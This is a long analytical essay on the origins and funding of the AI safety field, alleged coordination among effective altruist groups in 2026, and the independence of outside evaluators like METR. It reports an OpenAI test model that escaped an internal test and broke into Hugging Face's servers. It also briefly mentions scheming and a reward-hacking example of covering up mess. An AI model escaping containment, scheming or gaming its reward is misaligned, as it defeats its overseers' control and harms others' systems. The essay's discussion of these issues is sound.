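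The charge of capture depends on what these people do in their new jobs. Willner and Nimmo were hired to stop customers from misusing a product, while the advocates whom Sacks attacks are trying to prevent a catastrophe. The two kinds of work require different skills and have different political effects.

Trust and safety work does overlap with AI safety. A guest on a Lawfare podcast used a Google DeepMind scheme that sorts large-scale harms from AI by cause. Its categories include misuse, such as a small group getting help with a biological weapon, and accidents, such as a military system that fails after its users had judged it safe. Trust and safety staff have relevant experience of misuse. A filter that blocks requests for a fake passport works much like one that blocks requests for a pathogen, and the same team may maintain both. Staff learned far less in their old jobs about whether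 a model will hide its aims from its developers.

Trust and safety professionals have also begun to take an interest in AI safety, but later than we would expect if AI safety had grown out of their field. Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer (2025), in *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan*, discussed how lessons from the platforms might apply to AI. Sullivan heads an industry partnership on trust and safety. In July 2026 Masnick and his co-host recorded an episode of their podcast on stage at TrustCon. Among other topics, they discussed an OpenAI test model that had escaped and broken into another company's servers, the kind of event AI safety researchers had long warned about. By then AI safety had been a separate field for well over a decade.

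### Where AI safety came from

The idea that intelligent machines might be hard to control dates back to at least 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines. He added that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which came to focus on how to control such machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects.

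Effective altruism developed alongside Bostrom's institute, among other Oxford philosophers, and at first dealt mostly with global poverty. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced many readers to the risk from advanced AI. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute gathered AI researchers in Puerto Rico to discuss this risk. Soon afterwards, a $10 million gift from Musk funded one of the first large rounds of research grants.

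Early AI safety researchers worried that people would give AI systems badly specified goals. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, uses a cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, or, if its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up. A rule against hate speech would not help with either problem. The field's founders were philosophers, computer scientists and amateurs, and none came from a platform's moderation team.

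The two fields both began around 2000, trust and safety in response to dishonest sellers on eBay and AI safety out of concern about machines that did not yet exist. The Stanford and University of Washington centres opened only in 2019, when AI safety already had institutes, donors and a research agenda. AI safety therefore cannot have originated in trust and safety, though parts of what it became after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 could have. Companies then had a product that needed both kinds of work, and they began to call both "safety".

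The evaluators at the centre of Sacks's complaint mostly came from the older AI safety community. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examined the organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum and found a network built on effective altruist money and former employees of AI companies. He describes the career of Page Hedley, who runs the standards group Guidelight, as fairly typical. The roles he lists, none of them at a social media company, were policy and ethics adviser to OpenAI, fellow at a Georgetown University centre on technology and security, and director of AI grants at Longview Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder.

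Bak-Coleman is unsympathetic to these groups and calls warnings that AI may destroy humanity "crank claims". He is also a former researcher at the University of Washington centre that helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, so his views are some evidence against the idea that disinformation researchers moved into AI safety as a bloc.

### Who signed the evaluators' letter

More than 100 people signed the letter that Sacks linked to, and the AI Evaluator Forum lists the notable signatories with their current positions. As a small check, the breakdown below groups the first twenty names by main background, using some knowledge of their earlier careers.

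| Main background | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| University computer science | 5 | Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Arvind Narayanan, Yejin Choi, Jose H. Orallo |
| Law, philosophy or political science | 4 | Daniel E. Ho, Rob Reich, Seth Lazar, Robert Trager |
| Building or testing AI models | 4 | Jacob Steinhardt, Rayan Krishnan, Micah Hill-Smith, Stella Biderman |
| Government or policy organisations | 3 | Vinh Nguyen, Ben Buchanan, Andrew Freedman |
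| Policy research at OpenAI | 2 | Daniel Kokotajlo, Miles Brundage |
| AI ethics | 2 | Joy Buolamwini, Rumman Chowdhury |

Only Chowdhury is known for a job at a social media platform. She led a Twitter team that studied bias and other harms in the company's algorithms, which is different from deciding which posts to remove. Some of the others are not sympathetic to the usual case for AI safety. Narayanan is a prominent sceptic of predictions of catastrophe, and Buolamwini is known for showing that facial analysis systems made more errors on women with darker skin.

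Some of the placements are debatable, and Steinhardt could as well go with the university computer scientists. The bigger weakness is the sample, which is small and not random. The forum put a Nobel laureate first, and an organisation that wants to look broad has good reason to put varied and famous names at the top. Even in a random draw of twenty from a large group, finding one person with a platform background would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 25%, at the 95% confidence level. The people who would work inside AI companies might also have quite different careers from those who signed the letter, and the origin of the letter's ideas can't be traced from a list of names.

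### Institutions and methods

Few institutions moved from trust and safety into AI policy, though the National Endowment for Democracy extended its work to AI. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group that had long worked on online speech, belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum. But Bak-Coleman names it as one of the few members outside the effective altruist network. The Biden administration put its AI Safety Institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards, rather than in CISA.

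Supporters of outside evaluation also took their models from fields other than platform moderation. Bak-Coleman traces the embedded evaluator to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors at power plants. Other proposals for auditing AI companies cite the checks on financial statements, consumer products and food. Platform moderation would have been a poor model for outside evaluation because the platforms mostly policed themselves.

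The case that AI policy drew on trust and safety is much stronger for methods, and strongest for content rules. When AI companies first wrote policies for their chatbots, they used categories familiar to Facebook moderators, including hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. They built software to detect each category and closed the accounts of repeat offenders. Willner's career was one way this knowledge reached AI companies, but they could also have copied it from published platform rules.

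AI companies' transparency reports also clearly grew out of those published by internet platforms. Google began publishing figures on government requests in 2010, and other companies later added counts of the posts they removed and accounts of the influence campaigns they found. OpenAI's reports on malicious use of its models follow the same form, and Nimmo has worked on both platform and OpenAI reports. AI safety groups now value the practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) ranked OpenAI second among the companies it assessed, partly because OpenAI regularly disclosed such misuse. The index also graded companies' plans for keeping human-level AI under control, a subject with no counterpart in social networks' reports, and gave none higher than a D.

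The term "red-teaming", for having testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, comes from American military exercises of the Cold War, not from the platforms. Computer security firms adopted it long before anyone applied it to chatbots. AI companies then used the practice to look for both trust and safety problems and the dangers that AI safety advocates worry about. According to Sherwood News, OpenAI recruited testers with expertise in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as well as in disinformation, and asked them to try things like planning a cyberattack or an influence campaign. By contrast, OpenAI says its independent outside evaluations focus mainly on biosecurity, cybersecurity, self-improvement and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The last two subjects come directly from older worries about controlling AI.

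At least one important method went the other way, from AI safety into content control. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them concerned about the long-term control of AI, showed that they could train a system on human judgments of which of two behaviours was better. They wanted to teach machines goals that nobody could write down precisely. Companies later used the same technique to make chatbots polite and get them to decline requests that broke the rules. By 2023 this technique from alignment research shaped much of what chatbots would and would not say, so Andreessen had noticed something real, although he was wrong about who had been using the word "alignment".

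### Who decides what an AI system says

Critics worry that whoever defines safe AI will influence what people hear. Andreessen expected AI to become the "control layer for everything" and thought the fight over its output would matter far more than the fight over social media. The Foundation for Freedom Online adds that the people who define "safe" and "aligned" could also influence who gets to use the systems. Both concerns would apply even if no trust and safety staff had moved into AI policy.

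In one respect the problem is harder with AI models than it was on social media. The person who wrote a removed post knows what it said and can complain, yet even the plaintiffs in the *Murthy* case could not show which removals the government had caused. A developer shapes a model's answers in training, before anyone asks the question, so there is no deleted text to produce in court. A user who gets an evasive reply about a vaccine cannot compare it with the reply a differently trained model would have given.

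Much of what evaluators test, however, has little to do with opinion. Whether a model can help design a pathogen or break into a server is a factual question, and people who disagree about politics can agree that the answer matters. Andreessen himself accepts that any system that produces speech will have some restrictions. But evaluation can extend beyond such factual questions. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter want evaluators to examine "significant incidents of real-world harm" as well as dangerous capabilities, and they cite an evaluation concerned with mental health as an early use of the forum's standard. There are good reasons to test how a chatbot talks to someone in distress, but this involves a judgment about what the chatbot ought to say, and a similar judgment about political anger or medical dissent would be much more contentious.

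AI companies and governments can also make such judgments, and evaluators are not currently the most powerful of the three. The companies write the rules and train the models. Governments can pressure the companies, and the critics' own side has done so. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which required federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. An official who applies that standard has to decide which answers are biased, as the platforms' moderators once did.

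## Money and personal ties as evidence of coordination

A few donors fund much of the work on AI safety, and many of the people they support have known each other for years. Critics treat these ties as their main proof that AI safety groups act together. Most of the ties are easy to document, because the donors publish their grants and the people have spent years writing on public forums, but it is harder to decide what the ties prove.

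### How much money there is

The best-known totals come from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. In 2023 she counted about $500 million for work on existential risk from AI in publicly available grant data. A later count came to $883 million. She then explained in a post on X, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, that both totals were too low because the data had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Adding it raised them to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

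Fortune (2025) reported that she traced much of the money to a small circle of donors in effective altruism. It named Moskovitz; Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee; Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the exchange FTX, whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023. She called Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, "by far" the largest donor.

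The Future of Life Institute's money makes up more than two-fifths of the $1.5 billion, and almost all of it came from one gift of cryptocurrency that Buterin made in 2021. An organisation can spend such a gift over decades, so adding it to other funders' grants mixes savings with spending. Her totals also cover much more than advocacy. Fortune says the money is for efforts to "study or mitigate" the risk, which include a good deal of technical research, so it is wrong to quote $1.5 billion as the budget of a lobbying campaign.

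*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, reports that Open Philanthropy had granted $330 million to the field by 2023. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) gives $336 million, which is probably the same running total at a slightly later date. If Weiss-Blatt's first count defined the field similarly, about two-thirds of the money it covered came from this one funder.

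Campos runs a nonprofit that works on AI risk, so the chapter is partly an insider's account, but it does not play down the influence of the funding. Open Philanthropy paid for training programmes, fellowships, conferences, academic research and new organisations. Campos and Schiff write that this let the funder "express its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels". Open Philanthropy also gave $30 million, equal to about 9% of the $330 million, to OpenAI, a company that was trying to build the technology the field feared.

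That grant involved closer personal ties than most that critics now list. When Open Philanthropy announced it in 2017, it disclosed that its head, Holden Karnofsky, lived in the same house as two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky joined it in 2025. Campos and Schiff name Karnofsky, Christiano and Dario Amodei as the three people who did most to turn the field towards industry after 2015. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

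Recent grants are larger, and future ones may be much larger. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That grant is more than a tenth of everything the funder had given the field by 2023. Stan estimated the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and said it depended on two companies going public. Pirate Wires (2026), which is hostile to effective altruism, estimated that the shares in OpenAI and Anthropic already pledged to philanthropy would be worth "well over $100 billion". Anthropic has since gone public. But these figures are forecasts and pledges, and the people who made the pledges can also give to other causes, such as malaria prevention or their old universities.

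AI ethics has attracted comparable funding, mostly from older foundations with broader interests. In November 2023 ten of them, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. In October 2025 a coalition called Humanity AI promised $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year. Open Philanthropy's $330 million over the eight years from 2016 to 2023 averages about $41 million a year, though its grants were growing quickly by the end. The comparison is rough because the foundations' pledges also cover education and culture. Still, the common view that AI safety is well funded while AI ethics has almost no money looks out of date.

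Both fields have very little funding compared with AI development. Anthropic raised $30 billion in one funding round in February 2026, twenty times Weiss-Blatt's highest total for AI safety funding across all years. This gap is a poor measure of political influence, since a policy paper costs far less than a data centre. But it explains why Campos and Schiff think power in the field has shifted from nonprofits and universities to the companies, which can pay far higher salaries and have the models that researchers want to study.

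### The events of July to September 2026

On October 29, 2026, the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published the fullest case that these donors and friends coordinated a campaign. In *INVESTIGATION*, Wang (2026) alleges "a premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. The argument depends on a sequence of events that summer.

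On July 21, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that OpenAI's models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, two House members, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced separate bills on advanced AI. On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

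Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8 after three years working on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a hostile history of the AI safety community, quotes Coxon's farewell note, in which he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was "not a marketing stunt". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by the next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet.

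The last step was an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which said developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models so that work on the risks could keep up. The first reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer.

Wang alleges that effective altruists "instrumentalize[d]" the break-in at Hugging Face, along with the letter and the resignation, to gain influence, but does not say that anyone staged the break-in. On July 9, twelve days before the disclosure, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a plan for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", which would stretch the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. This supports Wang on one point, because it shows that the campaign for a slowdown did not begin as a reaction to the incident.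 But campaigners of every kind prepare proposals in advance and press them when an accident gets people's attention, as people who want stricter rules for aircraft do after a crash.

The letter itself fits Wang's account less well. He describes it as a call for the government to slow AI down, but it asks the government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would make pacing possible. It says industry and society "may need the option to buy time", and it does not mention Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause". Wildeford is a long-standing effective altruist, so he has an interest in making the letter sound moderate, but the text supports him.

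Wang is more accurate about some of the signers. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote on the letter's website that "going slower" would provide much-needed time, and Amodei asked for a slowdown less than two months later. Others had doubts. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive, and Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult.

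### The links through Guidelight and Encode

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter, as The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* reported at the time. The Decoder wrote that the two groups helped organise it. Wang is right about their role and also connects each of them to effective altruism.

The ties are strongest for Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight. Wang lists Hedley's Effective Altruism Forum account, which dates from 2015, a talk at one of the movement's conferences in 2016, and a job as a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Bak-Coleman's study of the evaluators also records the Longview job. This record shows that Hedley has belonged to the movement for a decade.

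Wang's next step in tracing the money is much weaker. Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, which gave away Bankman-Fried's fortune, but the fund collapsed with FTX in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley's time at Longview. The link associates Guidelight with a notorious name but doesn't show who paid for anything in 2026. Wang also points out that Hedley advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, but Guidelight's funding could be quite different.

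The case against Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, is weaker. Wang says Adler worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, "founded by fellow effective altruist Jason Crawford". But Crawford is better known as a leader of progress studies, a separate movement that celebrates industrial and technological growth. In 2021 he wrote a post on the Effective Altruism Forum trying to identify why the two movements disagree. Adler had also spent about four years at OpenAI, much of it working on safety, which is a more obvious reason for him to care about the subject. Wang's remaining link is Adler's donation to a political committee that gets most of its money, through another group, from Anthropic. Since Adler gave this money rather than receiving it, the donation suggests that he and Anthropic have similar political aims, but it is not evidence that Anthropic pays Guidelight.

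Encode does have a direct financial tie, since it lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money, among its supporters. But it began with a classic AI ethics cause and took up catastrophic risks later. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, as a high school student, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithms for scoring defendants' risk. A critic might suspect that donors drew Encode towards their own concerns. Comparing the dates of the grants with the dates when its programme changed would test this.

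Wang also notes that Anthropic ranks high among the sources of campaign money for both Lieu and Obernolte. Such rankings combine gifts from a company's employees and its political committee, and federal law bars companies from contributing to candidates directly.

Links of this kind are easy to find in Silicon Valley. Peter Thiel co-founded the Stanford Review, the newspaper that published the investigation, in 1987. According to Campos and Schiff, he was later the lead donor to Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky introduced him to the founders of DeepMind, and he became its first investor. The newspaper's co-founder was therefore an early patron of AI safety, but this does not show that its reporters work for the movement.

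### What the links could mean

A connection between two groups might mean that they share a donor, that their members share beliefs, that they have worked together on a campaign, or that somebody is directing them. Wang's article moves between these meanings, and the evidence for each is different.

Many groups in the field plausibly share a donor, but Wang does not establish that Guidelight and Encode do. Wang cites the careers and political donations of Guidelight's leaders, and Encode's list of supporters. This evidence links both groups to effective altruism in general, a movement of many thousands of people with several large donors.

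Hedley, Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei have all said or written that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and this shared belief could by itself explain why they reacted alike. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without ties to a company. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Alexander also observes that leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies.

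The documents also establish that these groups sometimes coordinate through ordinary coalition work, and that some do so openly. Two nonprofits helped organise a letter that employees of rival companies signed. People in the field also meet to discuss strategy and then write about it. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) is a list of questions about funding that Chen prepared for an AI safety strategy summit in October 2026, with comments from about five others. He posted it for Funding Strategy Week, a public discussion held by the Effective Altruism Forum.

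Central direction is the most serious allegation and has the least support. Anyone who directed the whole sequence would have needed influence over a Democratic and a Republican congressman, executives at competing companies, and a researcher who quit his job. Goertzel writes that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest, which is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, and Goertzel acknowledges that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". Goertzel argues that Coxon held these views before he joined either company and that friends in the movement helped publicise his departure. Both could be true without anyone having told him to resign, since people about to make a dramatic public statement usually ask friends for help.

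The field's long-running quarrels also count against central direction, since one person in charge would probably have settled some of them by now. Campos and Schiff describe a dispute over Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. One side thinks it sped up a dangerous race, while the other replies that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant may have drawn some attention to safety. Grantmakers also disagree about whether Anthropic does more good than harm, and about whether to pause AI development or use AI models to automate safety research.

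Critics could make a better argument from the same funding. A large donor can shape a field by choosing whom to fund, without giving any orders. Researchers who share the donor's view of the danger get salaries and assistants, the rest find other work, and after ten years those who remain sincerely agree with each other. Campos and Schiff's account of Open Philanthropy's influence is consistent with this. Such selection would explain why the groups react alike, and it is a reasonable worry about who gets heard. But this charge differs from Wang's because it does not require anyone to plan anything.

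### Why a shared funder is weak evidence

The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that 60% of the groups in a field receive money from the same funder, and that someone picks two groups at random. The chance that both have the funder is

0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or 36%.

The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.84, or 84%.

An investigator who checks any two groups will therefore find that the funder supports both more than a third of the time, and at least one five times out of six, even if no two groups in the field have ever spoken to each other.

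Suppose the investigator starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that two particular groups are carrying out a joint plan. Suppose also, to favor the theory, that groups with a joint plan always share this funder. Finding the funder behind both groups should raise the estimate to about 24%, because 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.36) ≈ 0.24, which still leaves a joint plan much less likely than not. Learning only that at least one of the groups has the funder should raise the estimate to about 12%.

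Looking for many kinds of link weakens the evidence further. Wang counts employers, advisory posts, conference talks, forum accounts, donors and political gifts. If five kinds of link each had a 30% chance of turning up between two unconnected groups, and the chances were independent, at least one would turn up 83% of the time. In a small field the chances are not independent, since someone who once worked for a funder is also likely to have spoken at the conference. Several links may therefore show little more than that a person belongs to the movement.

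Two groups that work on the same letter probably resemble each other more than a random pair would, so a common donor is even less surprising. A rare tie would be much stronger evidence. If only 5% of groups had a certain funder, two unconnected groups would both have it just once in 400 cases, and an investigator who found such a pair would have good reason to look further.

### What would be strong evidence

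The case would be much stronger with documents that are hard to explain without a plan. These could include an email from before September 8 in which a funder's staff prepared the publicity for Coxon's resignation, a grant agreement that required a group to back the letter, or records showing that a group dropped its position after a donor complained. Investigators could also check whether groups without ties to the donors behaved differently that summer. If those groups made the same demands at the same time, donor influence would explain very little about why the funded groups acted alike.

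Weiss-Blatt's best evidence is also documentary, but it concerns a different question, which is how effective altruists present themselves. Her Techdirt article *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* collects years of forum posts in which they discussed this. In 2011 a high-school student wrote on one forum that a related careers group always talked about lives saved. An influential member replied that this was the right public face for the group, and that it should "let hardcore members hear about x-risk", meaning existential risk. In 2015 Scott Alexander, who now defends the field against claims of a conspiracy, wrote that supporters of AI risk charities "should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

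These posts show that several prominent people wanted the movement to present itself differently to newcomers than to insiders. Alexander's part in this is a reason to treat his assurances with some care. Weiss-Blatt goes further and concludes that the founders planned from the start to mislead donors and recruits, but the posts only partly support that. They appeared on open forums, where some members objected, and a 2019 guide told effective altruists to mention a range of causes so that recruits would not feel tricked. The posts also predate the events of 2026 by years and contain no plan for them.

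The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a harder case for the field's defenders than Guidelight. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that Tarbell places journalists at news organisations including Bloomberg, Time and the Guardian, and pays their salaries. Its donors include Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The same funders therefore support both the advocates and some of the reporters who cover them, and a salary gives a funder more potential leverage than a forum account does. Showing that the donors used that leverage would require a story they ordered or stopped, or a comparison of the fellows' coverage with that of colleagues on the same desk. Even if the donors never interfere, this is a conflict of interest that readers should know about.

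### Replies, and the field's own worries

The funders have said fairly little about the charge of coordination. Open Philanthropy told Fortune in 2025 that it did not recognise the description of itself as a promoter of science-fiction doom. When The Philadelphia Inquirer asked about the movement's donors in April 2026, Coefficient Giving declined to comment and Tallinn did not respond. Anthropic says that governing AI well requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

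eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that by November effective altruists were trying harder to answer accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour. It also describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days who now denies any link to it. His denial may be accurate about his present views, but as an account of the past it is hard to reconcile with the shared house, the early investors and the brother-in-law on the staff.

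lukeprog, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, the main funder, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that misconceptions were growing among rationalists and effective altruists about what its AI team funds and why. In another post he credited most concrete progress on the worst risks to dozens of people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years". He was defending patient work over publicity, but a critic could fairly quote this as an admission that much of the movement's influence is out of public view.

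Some criticism of the field's finances comes from inside it. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, a fundraising appeal for a smaller grantmaker called the Long-Term Future Fund, argues that the field needs "independent funding voices" to balance the influence of AI companies. The fund estimates that $1 million pays for roughly ten years of one person's work and says it needs well over that amount each year. It has a financial interest in making this argument, but researchers whom the largest funder turns down do have few other places to apply.

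Celia Ford argued in Transformer, a publication about AI, that safety researchers had escaped the burdens of academia by building their own institutions, but had perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. A lawyer commenting on the article wrote that researchers without private means have to plan around what a funder will like, and advised them never to depend on a single source of income. Another reader thought the criticism was a few years out of date, because training programmes now recruit well beyond effective altruism and safety research takes place in companies, universities and government institutes.

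Chen raised a newer problem, which is that safety funding may depend on the value of AI companies. He suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth in AI, and the employees of AI companies who may become the next large donors certainly do. He asked what would happen to safety funding if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One commenter guessed that the chance of such a fall was "not that low" and reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, had estimated it at 10%. This dependence also supports Williams's complaint about the movement's closeness to the companies. Groups that campaigned for a slowdown would lose some of their future income if it cut the value of AI companies, so they have a financial reason to want it less than they say they do.

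## Outside evaluators and their independence

A financial stake in AI companies' success is most awkward for groups that judge whether those companies' models are safe. METR, a nonprofit with about 35 staff, is the best known of these and became the critics' main target in September 2026.

### What an evaluator does

A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests AI models or examines a company's safety practices. Until recently, most evaluators tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5 that covered, among other things, how long the model could work unaided. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, says such assessments can confirm a developer's claims and supply expertise the developer lacks.

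METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered companies as well as models. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and explained how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access close to that of its own staff. The evaluator Apollo Research argued for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It says tests of a finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally long before releasing it, and the risk then depends partly on whether the company's monitoring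 covers every use. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, also said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that public release was "no longer the important barrier for harm". Apollo is an interested party because it wants this kind of work. But the Hugging Face incident is good evidence for its view, since the incident began in an internal test.

### Why the role became contentious in September 2026

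In his September essay, Amodei made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan to slow AI development. He committed Anthropic to this step immediately, asked governments to require it of other leading companies, and gave METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. He compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on September 12, and Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for outside evaluators.

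These endorsements meant that evaluators, who had been publishing reports as companies' guests, might now confirm whether a company had kept a promise to slow down. Curi reported that the White House wanted the industry to police itself and that few people expected quick action from Washington, so the companies would probably choose the evaluators themselves. Administration officials had just spent a week denouncing effective altruism, and they saw a plan to station METR's staff inside AI companies as a gift to the movement, as Sacks described it.

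### The charge against METR

Curi described two links between METR and the companies it might oversee. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That is a reasonable answer about the investigation, unless he was already discussing the board seat during it. It does not address METR's later work at OpenAI.

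*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes the fullest case against METR and concludes that it is not a meaningful check. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded and Open Philanthropy funded. Gyges also cites Anthropic's ties to Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former head.

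Gyges also disputes that METR is financially independent. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units of text in which companies measure and sell the use of their models, and Gyges thinks these are worth millions of dollars. METR says on its website that it uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. The tokens for evaluations are hardly a fee, since an evaluator has to run a model to test it, but the others cover ordinary costs that METR would otherwise have to pay.

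METR's recent funding also includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving supported. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant this money for METR but admits having no proof. In August METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. The RAND money, if included, is about a seventh of that total.

In a post on X, Bass (2026) took the financial argument much further. He wrote that Dustin Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures, and that their value had risen from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Because the foundation pays for much of AI safety, he concluded that METR cannot afford to let Anthropic fail and that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll".

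The last claim is wrong about who pays METR. For the rest to hold, a harsh report would have to lower Anthropic's value, the foundation would have to give less as a result, and METR's own funders would have to pass on the cut. METR's staff would also have to expect this and soften their findings because of it. Still, a donor with billions of dollars in one company creates a conflict of interest that an evaluator of that company should disclose.

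Bass also thinks alarm about AI is good for Anthropic's business, which makes his theory hard to test. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the speed-up was significant and the report prompted calls for new regulation. Bass can call this free advertising for a powerful product, even if METR's defenders present it as a finding unwelcome to Anthropic. A better test would be whether METR is willing to report that Anthropic broke a safety commitment or that Anthropic's safeguards do not work.

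### The letter's five conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, published on September 18, sets out five minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. Several signatories run organisations that do this kind of work, so they are partly proposing the terms of their own employment. The conditions mostly protect evaluators from the companies and so do little to meet the critics' demand for safeguards against the evaluators themselves.

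Under the independence condition, AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. This addresses the most direct financial conflicts but still allows a flat fee, and an evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to please the client. The evaluator must also disclose and mitigate potential conflicts, which would include marriages, friendships and donors who own shares in the company, but the letter sets no standard for how much mitigation is enough.

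Companies should embed several organisations with differing viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements. This makes it harder for a company to rely on one friendly evaluator, but the company still chooses the evaluators. If the same donors support all of them, they may share the same assumptions. If each one studies a different risk, no risk gets a second opinion.

The condition on transparency addresses a company's interest in hiding bad results. Under it, evaluators could publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and could speak to the company's board without going through management. The company could ask for redactions only on limited grounds, such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and within a time limit. But an embarrassing fact can also be a trade secret, and the letter names nobody to settle disputes over redactions.

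An evaluator who expects a lawsuit or a loss of income after a harsh report may tone it down. The letter therefore asks for protection against retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering conclusion. These protections would make evaluators less dependent on the companies but not on donors. A donor who believes AI is extremely dangerous could still stop funding an evaluator for publishing a reassuring report, which worries critics of effective altruism more than retaliation by companies does.

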